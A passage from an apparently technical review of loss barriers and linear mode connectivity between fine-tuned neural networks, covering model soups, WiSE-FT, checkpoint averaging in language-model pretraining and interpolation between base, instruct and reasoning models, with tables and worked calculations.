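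RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, gives mixed evidence for this. When Juneja and colleagues repeated their MNLI experiment with it, the copies did much better on the word-overlap examples and didn't form clear clusters, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between copies of BERT. Longer pretraining may have removed the division into two strategies, but it did not put all the copies into one barrier-free basin. RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differed from BERT's, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer pretraining.

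Qin and colleagues provide better support, because they varied only the amount of pretraining. They retrained RoBERTa from random weights, saved it at several points and fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on MNLI with different random starts. Accuracy dropped along the path between copies of the earliest checkpoints, but not for checkpoints with more than 6,250 steps of pretraining, roughly 5% of the computation used for BERT. On this evidence, BERT had more than enough pretraining for its copies to be well connected, yet they still form clusters.

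Kwok and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. Ordinary fine-tuning runs differ in thousands of random choices, which makes it hard to say how easily a run can be knocked off course. Their method replaces all of these with one controlled disturbance:

1. Take a checkpoint from some point in pretraining.
2. Fine-tune it for a chosen number of steps, possibly very few.
3. Make two copies and add a small change to the weights of one. The change is either random noise or the direction of one extra training step, scaled to a chosen size.
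4. Fine-tune both copies to the end with exactly the same examples in the same order.
5. Interpolate between the finished models at 11 evenly spaced values of α and measure the barrier on the training data.

Without the disturbance, the two copies would finish with identical weights, so any barrier between them must come from the disturbance and how training amplified it. A checkpoint is stable if only a large disturbance produces a barrier. In tests on an image classifier, a single disturbance produced barriers no larger than those from continuing training with different random data orders, so the method tends to understate the instability of ordinary training.

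For language models, Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps on five tasks. Disturbances early in fine-tuning consistently produced larger barriers than disturbances later on, but more pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. The final checkpoint had the largest barriers of the three on two tasks: QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, a small dataset of the same kind as MNLI.

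The final checkpoint nevertheless produced the best fine-tuned models. Test accuracy on QNLI rose from 84% for copies of the first checkpoint to 89% for the second and 91% for the third, and on RTE it rose from 64% to 66%. Longer pretraining thus improved the fine-tuned models but made it harder to predict where in weight space they would end up. MultiBERT had also made about 100 passes over its pretraining data by the last checkpoint, so too little training is unlikely to explain the barriers.

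Later checkpoints also led to higher barriers in OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that predicts the next token. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints that had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. As with MultiBERT, the paper shows the barrier heights only in plots, and each result is an average of two runs.

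The researchers suggest that very long pretraining may fit the pretraining data so closely that the model becomes brittle when its weights change. Their evidence is that the last MultiBERT checkpoint was the least accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning, at 44% and 47%. This is weak evidence because both tasks have two possible answers, so a classifier with an untrained head should score near 50% whatever the quality of the features beneath it.

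Pretraining length therefore can't be the whole explanation, and its effect may not always go in the same direction. Qin and colleagues got their positive result by measuring test accuracy after fairly short pretraining, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured training loss and followed pretraining for much longer. A loss barrier can appear without a drop in accuracy if the mixtures become less confident but still rank the right answer first. Connectivity could also improve early in pretraining and deteriorate later, though the OLMo result shows no early improvement. Taking both measurements on the same checkpoints would help separate these possibilities.

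Barriers also vary among image models, so this is not simply a difference between language and images. Kwok and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same transformer architecture, one of which had an extra round of training on ImageNet before fine-tuning. The barriers between fine-tuned copies of that classifier were about ten times as high as those between copies of the other. In their ResNet-50 networks, however, longer pretraining lowered the barriers.

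### What a barrier between two copies implies about the base model

If the loss on a task rises sharply along the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same base model, no convex region of low loss for that task can contain both, because it would also have to contain the line between them. The base model therefore cannot share one such region with both fine-tuned models.

BERT cannot do MNLI before fine-tuning, so a definition of a basin that required low loss would exclude the base model. Juneja and colleagues instead call a region an ε-convex basin if the loss of any weighted average of models in it is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. A base model with a high loss can belong to such a region as long as the loss falls smoothly enough towards its fine-tuned copies. They prove that the convexity gap between any two models in the region is at most ε.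 If the gap between A and B is larger than ε, the three models cannot share an ε-convex basin, even if each copy connects well to the base model.

Both copies can still have barrier-free paths to the base model. Let x and y measure how far the weights have moved towards two different strategies, and let the loss be

L(x, y) = 1 − x − y + 2xy.

The base model is at (0, 0), with a loss of 1. Copy A is at (1, 0) and copy B at (0, 1), and both have a loss of 0. Along the line from the base model to either copy, the loss is 1 − α, which equals the chord, so there is no barrier. Halfway between A and B, at (½, ½), the loss is 0.5, a barrier of 0.5. Each strategy works alone, but the two interfere when averaged. An experimenter who tested only the lines from the base model would conclude that both copies had stayed in its basin.

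On MNLI, BERT may similarly be at a point from which training can descend into more than one basin. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between pairs of fine-tuned copies, which doesn't show whether either copy also has a barrier to the pretrained BERT. The barriers do show that starting from the same pretrained weights isn't enough to put every fine-tuned model in one basin.

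## Model soups and other weight averages

Averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from one base often produces a model that performs better than any of them. This would be very unlikely if high loss barriers separated all such models, so it is evidence that many of them share a low-loss region. The strength of the evidence depends on which models are averaged, whether any were dropped because they made the average worse, and which data the averaged model is tested on.

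### Uniform and greedy soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, then keep the copy with the best accuracy on held-out examples and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averaged the copies' weights, inspired by the shared basin that Neyshabur and colleagues had reported. The resulting soup is one network, so it takes no more compute to run than a single copy, whereas an ensemble has to run every copy and average their outputs.

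A uniform soup is the plain average of all the copies. A greedy soup adds them one at a time:

1. Sort the copies by accuracy on held-out examples and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average in the next copy and test the new soup on the same examples.
3. Keep the new copy if accuracy doesn't fall. Otherwise take it out again.
4. Continue until every copy has had its turn.

On the held-out examples, a greedy soup cannot do worse than the best single copy. On new examples it can.

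In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures with captions, to classify ImageNet photographs. They also tested the copies under distribution shift, using five sets of images that differ from ImageNet's (one contains sketches, for example). The accuracies were:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
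| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Second-best copy | 79.89% | 43.87% |

The greedy soup contains only five of the 72 copies. The uniform soup contains all of them and still did better on ImageNet than every copy except the best. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the copies at learning rates of up to about 10⁻⁴, but in a separate test they found a high error barrier at that rate. An average of many models can therefore be good even if there are barriers between some of them.

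The greedy procedure can also hide barriers by leaving models out. The researchers fine-tuned 58 copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model, and the greedy soup kept 14. The soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the copy with the best held-out accuracy. Some of the excluded copies were trained with one version of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Adding them to the soup caused a large drop in held-out accuracy.

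Gains on text were smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and two of BERT on four tasks, with 32 copies for each combination. Besides RTE and CoLA, the tasks were MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, and SST-2, in which it classifies the sentiment of film reviews. These are the scores for the base-size models, with 100 as the maximum:

| Model | Task | Best single copy | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
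|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MRPC | 88.3 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| BERT | RTE | 61.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 |
| BERT | CoLA | 59.1 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| T5 | MRPC | 91.8 | 86.4 | 92.4 |
| T5 | RTE | 78.3 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| T5 | CoLA | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| T5 | SST-2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

The greedy soup beat the best copy in ten of the 20 combinations of model and task and tied with it in the other ten. A tie may mean that the procedure kept only the first copy and averaged nothing. The largest gain was 2.1 points, for the largest T5 on RTE. RTE has 277 validation examples, so this is about six more correct answers.

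No uniform soup beat the best copy on any text task. This is consistent with the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between copies of BERT, but doesn't confirm them. The learning rates varied by a factor of 1,000, so some copies may have been poor before averaging, in which case the soup could be poor even without a barrier between them.

Comparing a soup with an ensemble helps distinguish these cases, because an ensemble uses the same models without averaging their weights. When Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, both did well at moderate learning rates. At high rates the ensembles did better than the soups, so averaging the weights lost useful information that the models still held.

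### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its base

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* proposes WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. Each mixture is a point on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The main experiments use CLIP, which can classify images before fine-tuning by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a lemon".

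For one of the larger CLIP models, the accuracies on ImageNet and on the same five shifted sets were:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Mean of the two accuracies | 81.4% | 71.0% |
| Equal mixture of the weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 percentage points and lowered it on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. The equal mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned weights was more accurate than either model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. No mixture's accuracy fell below the straight line between the two models' accuracies on ImageNet or any of the shifted sets.

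The shifted sets make this stronger evidence of a shared basin than ImageNet alone. On average, the base model is more accurate on them than the fine-tuned model, so the mixtures also work well on images where fine-tuning reduced accuracy. But classification accuracy doesn't show whether the mixtures keep a low loss on CLIP's pretraining task of matching images with captions.

One version of WiSE-FT fine-tunes only the last layer. The outputs are then a linear function of the weights that changed, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The usual classification loss is convex in the outputs, so the loss of averaged outputs is never above the average of the losses. A barrier is therefore impossible however different the two last layers are, and we can't learn anything about them from its absence.

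This simpler case also suggests why the mixtures do well. The base model was more confident on the shifted images, while the model with the fine-tuned last layer was more confident on ImageNet. Averaging their outputs gives more influence to the more confident model, which was usually the more accurate one on these datasets.

### Curvature and the gain from averaging

For networks that change in every layer, a quadratic approximation shows when averaging should help. Let δ = θ₁ − θ₀ be the difference between two models' weights. Let H be the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights, and suppose that H is the same everywhere along the path. If g is the gradient at θ₀, the loss at α is

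L(θ₀ + αδ) = L(θ₀) + α gᵀδ + ½α² δᵀHδ.

Setting α = 1 gives the loss of the second model:

L(θ₁) = L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The chord at α is (1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁), which equals L(θ₀) + α gᵀδ + ½α δᵀHδ. Subtracting it from the loss of the mixture cancels the gradient terms and leaves

½α² δᵀHδ − ½α δᵀHδ = −½α(1 − α) δᵀHδ.

The gradient cancels, so the result holds even if neither model is at a minimum. If the loss curves upwards along the path, δᵀHδ is positive and every mixture has a loss below the chord. The gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is δᵀHδ/8. If the loss curves downwards, there is a barrier of height |δᵀHδ|/8.

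Suppose two models each have a loss of 2.40 nats, their weights are a distance of 2 apart, and the curvature along the line between them is 0.08. Then δᵀHδ = 2² × 0.08 = 0.32, and the loss at the midpoint is 0.32/8 = 0.04 nats lower, or 2.36. A quarter of the way along the line, the loss is 0.03 nats lower.

If the second model's loss were 2.60 instead, with the same curvature, the midpoint would still be 0.04 below the chord, at 2.46, but this is worse than the first model's 2.40. A soup can therefore fail to improve on its best ingredient even without a barrier, because the other ingredients are worse. An equal mixture of two models has a lower loss than the better model only if δᵀHδ is more than four times the difference between their losses.

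The formula cannot hold over long distances. Doubling the distance quadruples the predicted gain, so two models with losses of 2.40 at eight times the distance would have a midpoint loss of 2.40 − 2.56 = −0.16 nats. Loss cannot be negative, so the curvature must change before that distance. The CLIP experiments show a similar limit, since averaging hurt performance at high learning rates, although it helped more when two copies had moved away from the base model in more nearly perpendicular directions.

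When the curvature changes along the path, the midpoint gain is one eighth of a weighted average of the curvature, with the most weight in the middle. The midpoint can therefore be better than both models and still lie on a ridge. In the earlier example of the convexity gap, an equal average is 0.02 better than either model, which would count as a success in a soup experiment, even though the average is on top of a ridge 0.08 high.

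### Features that interpolate across tasks

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested how curvature relates to the loss at the midpoint between two copies of a small image classifier fine-tuned with different settings. The largest curvature at the pretrained weights, multiplied by the squared distance between the two copies, explained about 90% of the variation in the gap between the midpoint loss and the average of the copies' losses. Distance alone explained 84% and curvature alone 78%.

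Their main result concerns what happens inside the network. Let f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) be the features in layer l, that is, the activity of its neurons for a given input. Two models have cross-task linearity if, in every layer and for every α between 0 and 1,

f⁽ˡ⁾((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≈ (1 − α) f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₀) + α f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁).

Averaging the weights then has nearly the same effect as averaging the features, layer by layer. This is surprising for a non-linear network.

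In one test, the researchers pretrained a small network on upright handwritten digits and fine-tuned copies on digits rotated by different angles. In another, they pretrained an image classifier on five categories of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies on other groups of five. For each pair of copies, they compared the features of the mixed model with the mixture of the two copies' features, using test images from both tasks. The two pointed in almost the same direction and had nearly the same length. In most layers, the copies' own features clearly differed, so the result isn't simply due to the copies being alike.

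The features interpolated more linearly when the model had more pretraining and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks had less effect.

Zhou and colleagues say that models fine-tuned on different tasks have linearly connected features but not a linearly connected loss. They call the loss connected if it is nearly equal at both endpoints and nearly constant between them. Pairs of models fine-tuned on different tasks often don't meet this definition, because a model fine-tuned on one task can do badly on another. They argue this from the definition and earlier work, and don't plot the loss along the paths between models.

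Unequal endpoint losses don't by themselves imply a loss barrier, however. If the outputs interpolated exactly, the mixture's loss would not exceed the straight line between the endpoint losses on any dataset, for the same reason as in last-layer fine-tuning. But the features interpolate only approximately, and later layers can amplify small differences, so these measurements make a barrier less likely but don't rule one out.

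A path without a barrier also doesn't guarantee a shared basin. Suppose that, on task A, the model fine-tuned for A has a loss of 0.2 and the model fine-tuned for task B has a loss of 3.0. If averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of 0.9, that is well below the chord's midpoint of 1.6, and the averaged model may be a useful compromise between the tasks. But the loss on task A doesn't stay low along the path, so the two models don't share a low-loss basin for that task.

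Averaging models fine-tuned on different tasks can still be useful. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the base CLIP model with six copies, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset, such as cars, food or textures. The average was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the base model on CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on. The result depended strongly on which copies they included. It shows that one average of these seven models works well on one dataset, but not how the loss changes between each model and that average. Low loss can also depend on retraining part of the averaged model. Gueta and colleagues, for example, fitted a new head to each averaged model.

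### Averages in released language models

Several language-model developers now routinely average weights as part of training. Some average separate runs that start from the same checkpoint, much like the copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the final stage of pretraining, the developers trained three copies on the same data in different orders while lowering the learning rate. They repeated this with six data mixtures, and each time the average of the three did at least as well as the best single run. The final 7-billion-weight model is an average of three such runs, and the larger models are averages of four.

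*Limite 1B* (2026) also varied the learning rate between three runs, which trained on about 6 billion tokens from the best sources in the pretraining data and some post-training data. The uniform soup scored higher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, than any of the three runs or the checkpoint they started from. These soups are good evidence that the runs share a low-loss region, since they average whole groups of copies without a greedy search. However, the runs in each soup were trained on very similar data.

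Other developers average checkpoints saved at different times in a single run. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance averaged checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant. With averaging, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

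Part of this gain is one that developers normally get by lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Suppose a run saves the weights θ₁, then θ₁ + u₁, then θ₁ + u₁ + u₂. The average of the three is

θ₁ + ⅔u₁ + ⅓u₂,

which shrinks the later update more than the earlier one, much as a falling learning rate would. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection into a method for replacing the falling learning rate with averaging. Li and colleagues tested the idea by continuing one run in two ways for 250 billion tokens. The average of checkpoints from the version with a constant learning rate was eventually about as good as the version with a falling one. The developers of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise found that the advantage of averaging narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, though they still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the base model for post-training.

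Li and colleagues also found that, after 204 billion tokens of training, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than the unaveraged model. Li and colleagues attribute this to unstable weights from early in training. The older checkpoints were presumably also weaker models, so this result alone doesn't show a barrier. Later in training, the spacing mattered less.

Li and colleagues use the same quadratic approximation to explain the gain from averaging k checkpoints. They assume that the curvature is positive in every direction, which means the averaged weights have a lower loss than the checkpoints' mean loss unless the checkpoints are all identical. They suggest that averaging works when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in somewhat opposite directions, but under their assumption, opposite deviations only make the gain larger. If the deviations are unrelated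 and raise the loss by the same amount, averaging ten checkpoints removes nine tenths of the loss above the minimum. Averaging does not remove any deviation that all ten share.

Averaging can also fail to improve a model while doing little harm. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tests several ways of averaging checkpoints from the end of pretraining. Some averages did slightly better on German tests but slightly worse on English ones, so the project kept a single checkpoint. The paper still interprets the results as evidence that the end of the run lies in a stable basin, which is reasonable, since a high barrier would have caused a much larger drop.

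Checkpoints from one run are often very close together. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, which span only about 8 billion tokens, with more weight on the later ones. The average was consistently better than any of the six. This shows that the loss is low around the final pretraining weights, but post-training changes the data and the objective and can move the weights in other directions. In the ByteDance experiments, starting supervised fine-tuning from an averaged checkpoint didn't consistently produce a better model.

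## Base models and their instruct and reasoning versions

The most direct way to test whether post-training moves a model out of the pretrained basin is to interpolate between a released base model and its instruct or reasoning version. For most pairs tested so far, the loss on general text changes smoothly along the path. The reported exceptions are a small Llama model and two Qwen models specialised in code and mathematics, but they come from a test whose path probably doesn't end at the real base model.

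### How far post-training moves the weights

Wang compared eight base models with their instruct versions, one block at a time. A block is a layer of attention heads and feed-forward neurons together with its normalisation weights, and these models have between 16 and 36 of them. For each weight matrix W in a block, Wang computed the cosine similarity between the base and instruct values, and the relative distance

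d = ‖W_instruct − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖,

and averaged both over the block. If the two matrices are equally large, d = √(2(1 − cos)), so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14.

| Model pair | Cosine similarity of blocks | Mean relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | above 0.999 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | above 0.999 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | above 0.999 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | above 0.999 | 0.045 |
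| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998–0.999 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991–0.995 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 |

Post-training makes small changes throughout the network. It altered all 291 weight arrays in Llama-3.1-8B and 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. Wang suggests that heavier reinforcement learning explains the larger distances in the Llama-3.2 models, but acknowledges that the families also differ in architecture and data, so comparing eight pairs can't establish the cause.

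Some instruct models are farther from their base. In the appendix, Wang reports a relative distance of 0.61 between the base and instruct versions of Gemma-1-2B, about four times the largest value in the table. Wang did not interpolate between them.

Distance is also a poor guide to function. In one control, Wang multiplied a block's normalisation weights by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the following weights by the same factors. This left the function unchanged but made the distance between the base and instruct attention weights 7 to 23 times as large. In another, randomly reordering the attention heads reduced their cosine similarity from about 1.00 to between 0.07 and 0.15. The high similarity in the table therefore shows that post-training left the heads in their original positions, but we still need the loss to judge whether the models are connected.

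### The loss on Wikipedia text

For the path test, Wang started from the post-trained model and moved either a single block or all the blocks together towards the base model's values in ten equal steps. At each step, Wang measured the loss on 24 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Starting model | Largest rise, one block moved | Largest rise, all blocks moved |
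|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.0000 nats | 0.00 nats |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.0004 nats | 0.00 nats |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 0.0016 nats | 0.00 nats |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.0062 nats | 0.00 nats |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 2.76 nats | 2.68 nats |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 nats | 6.73 nats |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 nats | 7.75 nats |

In the first four models, the loss fell steadily as all the blocks moved towards their base values, and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats below the instruct model's loss. Wang measures rises from the starting model's loss rather than from the chord, but these results still limit the size of any barrier. No tested mixture had a higher loss than the instruct model, and the chord never falls below the loss at the other end, so B at the tested points is at most the difference between the two ends, or 0.09 nats.

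Two models can behave differently even when the loss on Wikipedia text stays nearly flat along the path between their weights. When Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the Mistral instruct model with the base model's blocks, the loss on Wikipedia text barely changed, but the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. On 12 test prompts, the model also went from following the instruction to continuing the text, as a base model does.

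Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math come from continued pretraining of the Qwen2.5 base models on large collections of code or mathematics. In the four such models Wang compared, the blocks have a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the base model's, versus 0.9997 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version. Wang concludes that continued pretraining on this scale takes a model out of the region around its base, while standard post-training does not.

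### Where Wang's path ends

Wang writes only that all the blocks move together in the full test. A language model also has parts outside its blocks: the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, a final normalisation, and the output layer, which turns vectors into probabilities. Wang doesn't mention moving these in either the main text or the appendix. If they stayed at the post-trained model's values, the path ended at a hybrid that took its blocks from the base model and everything else from the post-trained model. A rise in loss towards that hybrid would not be a loss barrier between the base model and the post-trained model.

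The Qwen results suggest that this is what happened. The paths from the instruct, Coder and Math models are all supposed to lead to the same Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, so they should end at the same loss. The path from the instruct model ends slightly below its starting loss, which means that the base model predicts Wikipedia text well. But Wang describes the loss as rising by 6.7 nats from the Coder model to the base. If that path ended at the real base model, Coder's loss would have to be 6.7 nats lower than the base model's, which is impossible if the base model's loss is below 6.7 nats, because loss cannot be negative. So either the path from Coder peaks earlier and comes down again, contrary to the description, or it doesn't end at the base model.

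The Llama-3.2-1B result is suspicious for a similar reason. At the supposed base end, the loss is 5.91 nats, a typical probability of about 0.3% for the correct token, compared with 4% for the instruct model. A working base model should do much better than that on encyclopedia text. The results also suggest a problem outside the blocks. Replacing only the last block raised the loss by 2.76 nats, and also replacing all the earlier blocks hardly reduced that increase. If the last base block had failed only because it followed instruct blocks, the full replacement should have fixed it. A mismatch with the final normalisation or the output layer would remain in both cases. A fault in the evaluation could also explain the high loss. The unmodified base model's loss on the same passages would settle the matter, but Wang doesn't report it.

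The four flat paths are still good evidence, because they show that base blocks work inside the instruct model and that the interpolated models along the way work too. Going from this hybrid to the complete base model also changes the embeddings, final normalisation and output layer, and only that step is untested.

The results for Coder and Math are harder to use. Replacing any one of 27 of Coder's 28 blocks with the base model's version raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats, as did replacing any one of ten blocks in Math, while the same replacement did no harm in the instruct version. Continued pretraining therefore changed Coder and Math enough that the base model's blocks no longer work in them. But replacing a single block always produces a hybrid of the two models, and the test of all the blocks probably did too, so these figures don't measure the barrier between either model and its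 base. That barrier may well be high, given how far the weights moved.

The paper also contradicts itself in several places:

- The discussion says that the study measures the distance between weights and not the loss along a path, and the conclusion leaves the path test to future work, although the results section reports one.
- The abstract calls Coder independently trained, while the main text correctly says that it started from the Qwen2.5 base model.
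- The abstract says relative distances stay below 0.13, but the mean for Llama-3.2-1B is 0.156.
- An appendix gives mean distances of 0.016 for Mistral and 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B, which reverses their order in the main table.

The distances for the continued-pretrained models also seem to have been calculated with two different formulas. Coder-7B has a cosine of 0.64 and a distance of 0.83, close to the 0.85 expected for matrices with equal norms. Math-1.5B has a lower cosine, 0.53, so its distance should be larger, about 0.97, but Wang reports 0.47. Dividing by the sum of the two matrices' norms would explain why the reported value is about half the expected one. None of this affects the flat paths of the four instruct models, but the figures for Coder and Math need replication before anyone relies on their exact values.

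### Paths from Qwen3-4B-Base

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, interpolated between Qwen3-4B-Base and its post-trained versions, including an instruct model, which answers more directly, and a thinking model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first. They found no sharp loss barrier on the path to either.

On the Pile, a large collection of general text used for pretraining, the loss rises as the weights move from the base model towards the post-trained models. It falls on post-training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, because each model better predicts the kind of text it was trained on. The paper only plots these curves and doesn't calculate B, so its results rule out a large barrier more clearly than a small one.

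The researchers tested the paths because they wanted to explain a method for making smaller models. They removed about half the layers from the base model, then trained the remaining network, the "student", to imitate the full model. This took a billion tokens of general text and mathematics. They then calculated how the training had changed the student's weights and added the same change to students cut from the post-trained models:

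new student = untrained post-trained student + (trained base student − untrained base student).

On mathematics, the Qwen students made this way did about as well as separately trained students. An update learned on the base model was therefore also useful when applied to the instruct and thinking models. This would be surprising if post-training had rearranged the roles of neurons throughout the network. The paths between the base and post-trained students were also smooth.

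The method worked less reliably with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the change borrowed from the base student with the change that direct training produced in each post-trained student. The cosine similarity was 0.73 for the Qwen instruct model and 0.57 for the Qwen thinking model, but only 0.30 for the Llama instruct model. Yet Llama-3.1-8B had one of the flattest paths in Wang's test. A flat path between two models evidently doesn't mean that further training would change them in the same way.

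Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, studied a later stage of fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with long written reasoning. They plotted the loss around the weights before and after training and found a shallow bowl in the direction of fine-tuning. They had to extrapolate along that direction to reach a region of much higher loss, where it was about three times as high. They describe the starting model as pretrained, but it had already gone through post-training, so the result applies to the region around the instruct model and not to a path from the base model.

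### Mixing instruct and thinking models

Thinking models are more accurate than instruct models on hard problems but write very long answers. Several groups have interpolated directly between the two, since a mixture might keep most of the accuracy with shorter answers. These studies measure accuracy and answer length, so they give indirect evidence about the loss.

In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B on five sets of mathematics problems. The two hardest sets come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that contained the marker for a block of reasoning.

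| Thinking model's share of the weights | Mean accuracy | Tokens per answer, MATH-500 | Tokens per answer, AIME 2025 | Answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 1,741 | 8,384 | 0% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 1,933 | 9,280 | 0% |
| 50% | 85.3% | 3,213 | 10,533 | 64% |
| 70% | 89.9% | 4,617 | 16,086 | 100% |
| 100% | 88.2% | 6,668 | 21,340 | 100% |

Accuracy never falls far below the straight line between the endpoints, and the mixture weighted 70% toward the thinking model beats both endpoints. We would expect this if the two models share a low-loss region. That mixture also uses about a quarter fewer tokens than the thinking model on AIME 2025.

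The mixtures' style of answering changes much more abruptly than their accuracy. When the reasoning model's share is 30%, no answers contain the reasoning marker; at 50% some do, and at 70% practically all do. Part of the smooth rise in average length comes from the growing proportion of answers with the marker, although Yang and colleagues describe a smooth increase in "reasoning intensity".

An abrupt change like this doesn't require a loss barrier. Suppose the log-odds that an answer contains the marker rise in a straight line from −10 for the instruct model to +10 for the thinking model. When the thinking model's share of the weights is 30%, 50% and 70%, the log-odds are −4, 0 and +4, or probabilities of about 2%, 50% and 98%. The log-odds change at a constant rate, but nearly all of the change in probability happens between shares of 30% and 70%.

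The larger models in *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) show a similar pattern on MATH-500. The researchers mixed a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 instruct model with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same family, and a 32-billion-weight instruct model with Qwen's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The accuracies and lengths below are averages over the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

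| Reasoning model's share of the weights | 14B accuracy | 14B tokens | 32B accuracy | 32B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 532 | 84.5% | 516 |
| 20% | 81.2% | 564 | 85.3% | 575 |
| 40% | 87.1% | 722 | 87.9% | 612 |
| 60% | 84.5% | 1,281 | 91.5% | 1,192 |
| 80% | 90.3% | 1,940 | 92.9% | 2,141 |
| 100% | 91.5% | 2,617 | 90.2% | 3,133 |

Answers stay close to the instruct model's length until the reasoning model's share of the weights reaches 40%, then become much longer. The style changes at the same point in the paper's example, a simple question about a doubling population of bacteria. All the mixtures answer it correctly, but those with a share of up to 40% give a short list of steps, while those with 60% or more write out their reasoning as they go, work out the answer twice and check it.

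Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, likewise divide the path into three stages with distinct behaviour.

Lan and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so the full 32B reasoning model may have lost accuracy because it ran out of space, which would make the mixtures look better in comparison. The accuracy of the 14B mixtures dips at 60%, to about three points below the straight line between the endpoint accuracies. The researchers attribute such irregularities to differences in prompt format and in how the two models encode token positions. These settings aren't part of the weights, so interpolation doesn't average them, and a mixture can do badly because of them even if the weights are compatible.

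Yang and colleagues found a larger dip in their second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 20.0% of the problems and the reasoning model 43.3%. The half-and-half mixture also solved 20.0%, nearly 12 points below the midpoint of the two scores. Its answers were almost as long as the reasoning model's, averaging 15,330 tokens compared with 17,887, while the starting model's averaged 1,470. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of the gap, even with eight attempts at each. On GSM8K, which is much easier, the same mixture scored 91.9%, higher than either endpoint.

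Because of these results, Yang and colleagues choose a different mixture for each question. In one version of their method, a small trained model scores the mixing proportions and picks the best one. For the Qwen3-4B pair, this version raised mean accuracy to 91.6% and used 29% fewer tokens than the thinking model.

### A shared starting point is not a proof

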